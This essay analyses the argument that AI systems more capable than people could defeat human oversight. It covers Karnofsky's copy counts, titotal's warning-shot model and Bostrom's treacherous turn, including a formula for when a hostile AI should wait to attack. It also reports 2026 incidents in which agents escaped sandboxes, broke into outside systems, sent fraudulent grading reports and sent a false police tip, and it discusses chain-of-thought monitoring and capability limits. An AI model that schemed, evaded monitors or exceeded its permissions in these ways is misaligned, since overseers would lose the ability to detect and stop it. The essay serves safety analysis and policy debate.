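People might hope to be safe as long as no single AI system is much cleverer than they are. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues against this. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and no more. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he works out how many copies its developer could run:

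1. Training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run copies for a total of 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. Over a single year, that is enough for about 300 million copies.

This would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. If the software could run faster, the developer could instead run 30 million copies at ten times the speed. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

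The number of copies the developer could run depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running a copy. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computing power as assumed, the developer could run only 3 million. That would still be far more than the number of researchers at any company.

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies coordinate with each other against people. One objection is that rival companies and governments would all have AI and keep each other in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of the AI systems compared with those of people. But if half of the systems stayed loyal, people would have an enormous workforce too. His figures therefore leave open the possibility that people could prevail with AI help, but this would depend almost entirely on whether the helpers are loyal, because people alone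 would be badly outnumbered.

He also accepts that people could switch off the servers, and that this would hinder the copies. He thinks a large population would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown, but this is a guess about a conflict nobody has seen and is much less certain than the arithmetic.

### Would the fools rush in first?

titotal has argued that people would get plenty of warning. He calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins" principle, after a player in a well-known World of Warcraft video who charges at the monsters before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. If many AI systems want to take over, the first attack will come from whichever one most overestimates its chances. It will probably fail, and the shock will lead people to take precautions that ruin the plans of more careful systems.

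He illustrates this with a simple model, which he warns against taking too seriously. Each hostile system needs 10 years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, perhaps 80%. Each one estimates the time it needs, and the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of two years. The average time of the first attack then depends heavily on the number of systems:

| Hostile systems | Average time of first attack | Chance that none attacks too early |
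|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |

titotal also tried a version in which developers release better systems over five years. The time needed for a successful attack falls from 10 years to one, and the estimates become more accurate. In the median run, the first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the weak early systems had a head start. The hostile systems did win in another version, where preparation took a hundred years at first and one year by the end. Even the most reckless early system then waited so long that a competent later one struck before it.

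One objection to titotal's argument is that a sensible system would know its estimate might be wrong and allow for that. If every system in the first model waits six years longer than it thinks necessary, the chance that any of them attacks too early drops to about 1% with ten systems, but is still about 74% with a thousand. So the objection defeats the argument when there are few hostile systems, but is much weaker when there are many.

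However, the model treats every system's error as independent. Copies of the same AI would probably make much the same estimate, so Karnofsky's 300 million copies might give people no more warning than a single one.

titotal's argument also needs people to respond. He points to the September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl disaster, after which governments imposed restrictions that lasted for decades. He admits that a laughably bad first attack might make people complacent, but thinks a series of increasingly serious ones would not.

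### Would a capable system wait?

Bostrom's 2014 book describes the opposite pattern, which he calls the treacherous turn. A hostile system behaves well while it is weak, because it would lose an open conflict. It attacks only when it expects to succeed. People can learn little about its aims from its good behaviour in the meantime, since a friendly system would behave the same way.

Bostrom also imagined how a history of early failures might mislead people. Primitive driverless cars crash, better ones crash less often, and the same happens in one industry after another. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and they apply this lesson to a system clever enough to behave well for as long as it has to.

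Whether it would pay a system to wait depends on how long it can expect to survive. Let p be its chance of success if it attacks now, q its chance if it attacks later, and s the chance that it is still undetected and running by then. A system that cares only about succeeding should wait if

s × q > p

If p is 20% and q is 80%, waiting is the better choice when s is above 25%. A system whose developer will replace it in a few months may have a much lower s, and therefore a reason to attack early despite poor odds. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successor to share its aims.

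Bostrom's argument requires a system that can wait and can judge its own strength well enough to choose when to act, while titotal's requires only that at least one of many systems misjudges this badly or runs out of time. Both could be right about different systems. Patient systems could even learn from reckless ones by reading about their failures. And if developers get rid of every system that misbehaves openly, the hostile systems that remain will be the ones that hide their hostility.

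Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time. He compares AI systems to a population on the edge of revolution. Such a population mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to act together, and then it can go from peace to fighting very quickly.

Each side may get only one decisive attempt, because a system that fails may lose its access to computers and people who lose control may never regain it. A random error could ruin the system's attempt, but people couldn't count on that happening. If there are many hostile systems, people have to survive every attempt, so early failures are useful only if people change something after each one.

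### The warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents misbehaved in ways that tested both replies. The most serious case happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

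OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed that agents were reaching the internet and exchanging messages without permission. In early July, other staff repaired the system that the agents had misused, but they didn't know what the messages meant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents broke out again two days after the repair and nobody noticed. OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs, when a security alert led it to investigate.

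AI helpers might have shortened the delay. OpenAI already used automated monitors on much of its other work, but did not run them on these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident closely. But a day's warning could have been enough, since OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in within a day of the July alert.

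In other cases, AI helpers have failed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent took data from a government website without permission, and the AI system that graded its work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In the most recent case, on 6 October, the misbehaving agent was itself a grader that tried to submit fraudulent reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has pointed out that when a scoring program overlooks cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. Using a poor helper can therefore do more harm than using none.

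Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. The October case became public within ten days, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI had become faster at finding problems. Any October incidents that took months to discover would be missing from a list published in October.

Anthropic was slow too. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions on real websites. On 18 July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026) and told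 the police on 7 October (CBS News). The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but the delay would have been just as long if it had.

None of these agents is known to have been plotting to take over, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about a system that is plotting to. Anthropic said that in its own hacking incidents, the models stuck to their exercises, never tried to hide the evidence and never coordinated with other agents.

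Although OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, they coordinated by dividing up the work and sharing what they found. This makes Karnofsky's assumption that copies would work together more plausible. But the agents also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part or tried to stop others from copying private data.

They also misjudged their own position. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the test required more. They carried on for days, exposing themselves further without improving their scores. This supports titotal's expectation that imperfect systems will give themselves away. But the model mainly responsible was one of OpenAI's most capable, and people still took weeks to catch it. A system that was trying to hide could have stayed undetected for much longer, and METR, in its review of Anthropic's risk report, doubted that the company's methods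 would reveal a rise in risk.

### Did the warnings change anything?

One earlier warning worked much as titotal would hope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, built to work alone for long periods, which misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring access. It had learned from this model's failures but had not protected its tests of other models, and it published this account on 20 July, the day after the alert about the other agents.

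After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, extended its monitoring and set clearer rules about who could stop a run. In September, it also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

But on 20 September, another agent reached the internet from a training run that was meant to be offline. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case both that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It was the company's second halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

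OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The kill switch had failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, OpenAI said it could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So the precautions OpenAI took after July had not prevented another escape, but this time the company reacted in days instead of weeks.

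Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company built that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings.

Governments did less than titotal's argument would predict, although nobody had died and the agents had done limited damage. According to his office, the American congressman Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass a bill that year requiring companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Karnofsky had predicted that there would be scattered incidents of this kind and that people would keep using AI after them.

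## How much caution does the gap justify?

Step 5 of the argument is a rule about what people should not rely on. To turn it into advice, someone has to add what people could do instead and what the drawbacks would be. A developer who has given up on outwitting a future system can still try to make sure it shares people's aims, withhold the access it would need to do harm, keep its abilities within a range that people can check, or put off building it. A weak argument can justify a precaution with minor drawbacks, but delaying a technology that might cure diseases requires a much stronger one.

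### Assume that the opponent knows your defences

Security engineers have followed a similar rule for more than a century. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use only ciphers that would stay safe if the enemy captured a full description of them. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Secrecy then depends only on the key, which is short enough to change whenever somebody may have learned it. Kerckhoffs did not think the enemy always gets the description, but designers usually can't tell how much the enemy knows, and a cipher that is safe against a well-informed enemy is also safe against one who knows less.

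A modern encryption key might consist of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and being cleverer than the cipher's designers would not reduce the number of keys. The opponent would need to find a mathematical shortcut, steal the key or trick someone who has access to it. So engineers who assume a very capable opponent still look for defences that work almost as well against a more able one, and then they worry about the ways around them.

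By this standard the ring trick in Go is a poor defence, because a player who knew about it and could recognise it would avoid it. Disconnecting an AI system from the internet is better, because the system can't reconnect itself just by knowing that it is disconnected. But the designers may have overlooked a connection, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

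Kerckhoffs was writing for armies, which knew they had an enemy. AI developers do not know whether a future system will be hostile, so how much they should spend on defending against one depends on how likely hostility is and how bad it would be.

### Two ways of being wrong

If people overestimate an AI system's abilities, they delay something useful or add unnecessary safeguards, but they can correct the mistake when they discover it. If they underestimate the system and it takes control, they may never get that chance. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* contains an early version of this argument (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI system that is generally smarter than people). OpenAI wrote that it would be delighted if people who thought the risks were fictitious turned out to be right, but that it would operate "as if these risks are existential".

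The asymmetry does not settle the matter by itself, because a certain moderate cost can outweigh a small chance of a terrible one. Suppose that developers can go ahead now or spend a year on safety first. Let L be the cost of losing control for good, D the cost of the delay, p the chance of losing control if they go ahead now, and q the chance if they wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

(p − q) × L > D

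The numbers in the following example are invented. Losing control costs 100, and a year's work on safety halves the risk.

| Risk without delay | Risk after a year's delay | Expected loss avoided | Wait if delay costs 1? | Wait if delay costs 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 | No | No |
| 2% | 1% | 1 | Break-even | No |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 15% | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree about whether to delay if one thinks a delay would do ten times as much harm as the other thinks. The decision also depends on how people use the year. If they learn nothing, q equals p and even a delay that does little harm isn't worthwhile. If a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime, q could be higher than p.

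With the same numbers, delay is worthwhile for only three years. If the risk starts at 10%, each year of work halves it and each year of delay loses 1, the first year avoids an expected loss of 5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. A fourth would avoid only about 0.6, which is less than the 1 lost by waiting. An enormous L wouldn't justify unlimited delay either, because delay has its own small chance of disaster, such as a pandemic that better technology would have prevented, and a larger L gives that chance more weight too.

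The intelligence gap affects only part of the risk. People lose control in this way if a system's aims conflict badly with theirs and they then fail to stop it, so

p = m × f

where m is the chance of such a conflict and f is the chance that people fail to stop the system if there is one. The intelligence-gap argument concerns f. Suppose that m is 10%. If people would have a good chance of outwitting the system, so that f is only 20%, then p is 2% and a year's delay at a cost of 1 just breaks even. If the gap is so wide that f is 90%, then p is 9% and the case for waiting is strong. But if m is only 0.5%, p cannot exceed 0.5%, and the year's delay isn't worthwhile however wide the gap.

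METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, has come close to estimating these quantities for real systems. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples omitted from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

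In the terms used above, METR thought p was low because f was low, and it had no firm grounds for thinking m was low. This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is little evidence about their successors. If m stayed at 10% while f rose from 1% to 50%, the risk would rise from 0.1% to 5% without any model becoming more hostile.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The intelligence-gap argument doesn't rule out every safeguard, though critics often complain that it does. They reason that if a sufficiently capable system can get round anything people think of, then monitors, test environments and off switches are all useless, and the only safe course is never to build it. But some safeguards would still work even if the system had full information about them. A program that checks mathematical proofs would, because a false proof doesn't become valid when a cleverer system writes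 it. An off switch would also work if the system had no means of disabling it or, as Russell proposes, no reason to. Safeguards that depend on secrecy, such as hidden traps, may still catch the weaker systems that come first.

The complaint still has some merit. As the intelligence gap widens, fewer safeguards pass the test, and those that do often work by making the system less useful, as with the machine that people keep in a cave and never ask for anything.

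Critics also object that no evidence could refute the argument, because believers call an AI system's misbehavior a warning and suspect a well-behaved system of waiting for a better time to misbehave. Parts of the argument have been open to refutation, though. KataGo's losses counted against step 2, and titotal's wins at queen odds counted against a careless version of step 4. But the aims of a system that may be able to hide them are hard to test.

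Probability theory shows how much a good test result is worth. Suppose that people think there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, that a friendly system always passes a certain test, and that a hostile one gives itself away half the time. When the system passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

If a hostile system usually recognises the test and fails it only 2% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system is hostile only from 10% to 9.8%. Good behaviour is still evidence, but it becomes weaker as systems get better at recognising tests. Evidence from inside the system could count for more. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, and their method had reliably caught models that other researchers had secretly trained to deceive, a clean result would be strong evidence that a model wasn't hostile. Anyone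 who makes the intelligence-gap argument should be able to say in advance what evidence of this kind would reassure them, and if they can't, critics would be right to dismiss their version of it.

Another objection is that the argument assumes the conflict it is used to warn about. It does, but only as an engineer assumes a fire when asking whether people could escape a burning building. The chance of escape matters whether or not a fire is likely, but it isn't evidence that one will break out. Likewise, the intelligence gap isn't evidence for m. That evidence has to come from the difficulty of stating objectives correctly, the usefulness of resources and survival for almost any goal, or what AI agents have already done. The objection does succeed against anyone who concludes that people will lose just because they would lose if such a conflict occurred.

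### From a halt to full speed

Much of the disagreement about how fast to develop AI comes from different estimates of these quantities. Yudkowsky and Soares think both m and f are close to 1 for any superintelligence that developers could build with current methods. They also doubt that a short delay would help, because they think nobody is close to knowing how to give such a system the right aims. They therefore want a worldwide halt. In their book they propose a treaty under which governments would monitor every collection of AI chips above a threshold, which they suggest setting as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They accept that governments might have to use force against a data centre that broke the treaty. Such a halt would have very serious downsides, so the case for it depends heavily on their estimates of risk.

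The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for less. Its signatories, who include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The prohibition would not apply to weaker AI systems. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. A developer also might not know in advance that its next model would be a superintelligence.

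In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) admits that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI. He expects AI systems in the next few years to improve by jumps at least as large as recent ones, and to do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. Like the intelligence-gap argument, his argument requires AI to surpass people in enough abilities, but not in all of them.

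Pachocki's main worry is that monitoring is falling behind. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. During training, OpenAI rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. These last two changes are increases in ability, so the safeguard weakens as the gap widens.

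Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. These positions are compatible if rivals would go ahead regardless, because OpenAI would then lose its lead by slowing down alone and would reduce the risk very little. His strongest reason for continuing quickly was the need for AI defences against other people's AI. In the example's terms, faster progress might lower f for some systems while raising it for others.

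Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society *resilient*, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. They favour measures such as securing software and reporting incidents, which are useful under many predictions about AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody. They have also argued that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably enough to base policy on it. This is a fair criticism of treating the invented numbers above as a forecast. But governments still have to choose, and one that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as though p were small.

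OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the view that AI is a "normal technology" as one of two schools of thought. On this view, AI will spread much as the printing press and the internet did, so society will have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. OpenAI agreed for systems about as capable as those of the time, but took the other school's view of superintelligence. It still asked governments and industry to build an "AI resilience ecosystem", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports. Resilience is attractive because it lowers f, or limits the damage, without delaying AI much. But resilience takes time to build, and the Zero Energy results suggest that defenders may have only one generation of models in which to adapt.

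Others think delay is the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cost lives. Bostrom's 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, but in 2026 he argued that building it is like risky surgery for a patient with an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. OpenAI gave a practical reason for going ahead in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult.

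The medical argument has a limit, even on generous assumptions. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, and losing control of it would kill everybody. A year's delay would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than about 0.7 percentage points. So someone who cares only about people alive today should still want to wait while safety research is progressing quickly, and should stop waiting once it slows down. Bostrom suggested reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little from a year's delay.

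### A limit on the gap itself

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree to limit the gap directly. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is both a reason to keep building AI and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, a position very different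 from OpenAI's in 2023.

Altman and Brockman also claim that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, a very wide gap is a problem even without the conflict of aims in step 3 of the intelligence-gap argument.

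Whether they are right depends on what control means. People would presumably keep control of a perfectly aligned system in the sense that it would stop when they told it to. But they might not know when to tell it, much as someone who signs contracts in a language they can't read leaves the decisions to whoever drafts them. They might be as safe as Hinton's baby, and as dependent on somebody else's judgement. The claim is more worrying for a system that is only nearly aligned, because people who couldn't follow its reasoning would be unlikely to notice the remaining error.

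Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check that developers kept to it, or say what would happen to a developer that did not. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh in one respect, since a limit that loosens over time can still bind a developer if somebody else decides when to loosen it. But with nobody in that role, each developer would decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

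Anthropic announced smaller but more definite steps on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI had already paused training in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies have accepted delays of weeks, while the *Statement on Superintelligence* might require years.

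### Measuring the gap with perplexity

Any limit on capability needs a measure of capability. A week before the proposal, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*, in which it learns to give a probability to every possible next word. If it gives the correct word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. In general, if the model gives the n words that actually follow the probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, then

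perplexity = (1 / (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64 also has a perplexity of 8, because 2 × 4 × 64 = 512 = 8³. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead and call it the *loss*.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematical breakthroughs, and he expects the next abilities at around 2.0. Small changes in loss have accompanied very large changes in what models can do.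 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore enforce a loss limit of 0.70 without knowing what a model at that level could do.

Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

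On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures only the result of pretraining, while much of what makes a model capable comes from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years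 later and could do far more.

Kaplan also expected a cap on loss to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. For example, a poor grader can reward an agent for cheating. In terms of the worked example, a cap could therefore slow the growth of f but also raise m.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Using models whose weights anyone can download, he estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as among the best such models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If so, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' models. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into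 everything else.

Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any word with a Z in it. One such word in the test would make its perplexity infinite, so the model would look incapable and satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot this at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Even honest developers' scores are hard to compare, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. A model that splits a word in half and has a perplexity of 3 on each half predicts the word as well as a model that treats it as one piece and has a perplexity of 9.

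A cap also doesn't stop researchers from discovering better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods would accumulate unused, and that a company could then make very rapid progress if the cap ended or the company broke it. Such a jump would leave people less time to learn from weaker systems. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, since it would slow development somewhat and give the industry a standard to improve on, but they would prefer that it also limit progress in training methods.

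Perplexity is also a weak limit on how far AI may exceed people because it doesn't measure the gap. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, including models that couldn't threaten anyone. A model's score at predicting the next word doesn't show how far ahead it is in the abilities that would decide a conflict, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy. Perplexity could still be a useful alarm, because a sharp fall in a new model's loss would give its developer reason to stop and test those abilities before continuing. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party would have to judge whether developers were keeping to the limit, and Pachocki did not say who that should be.
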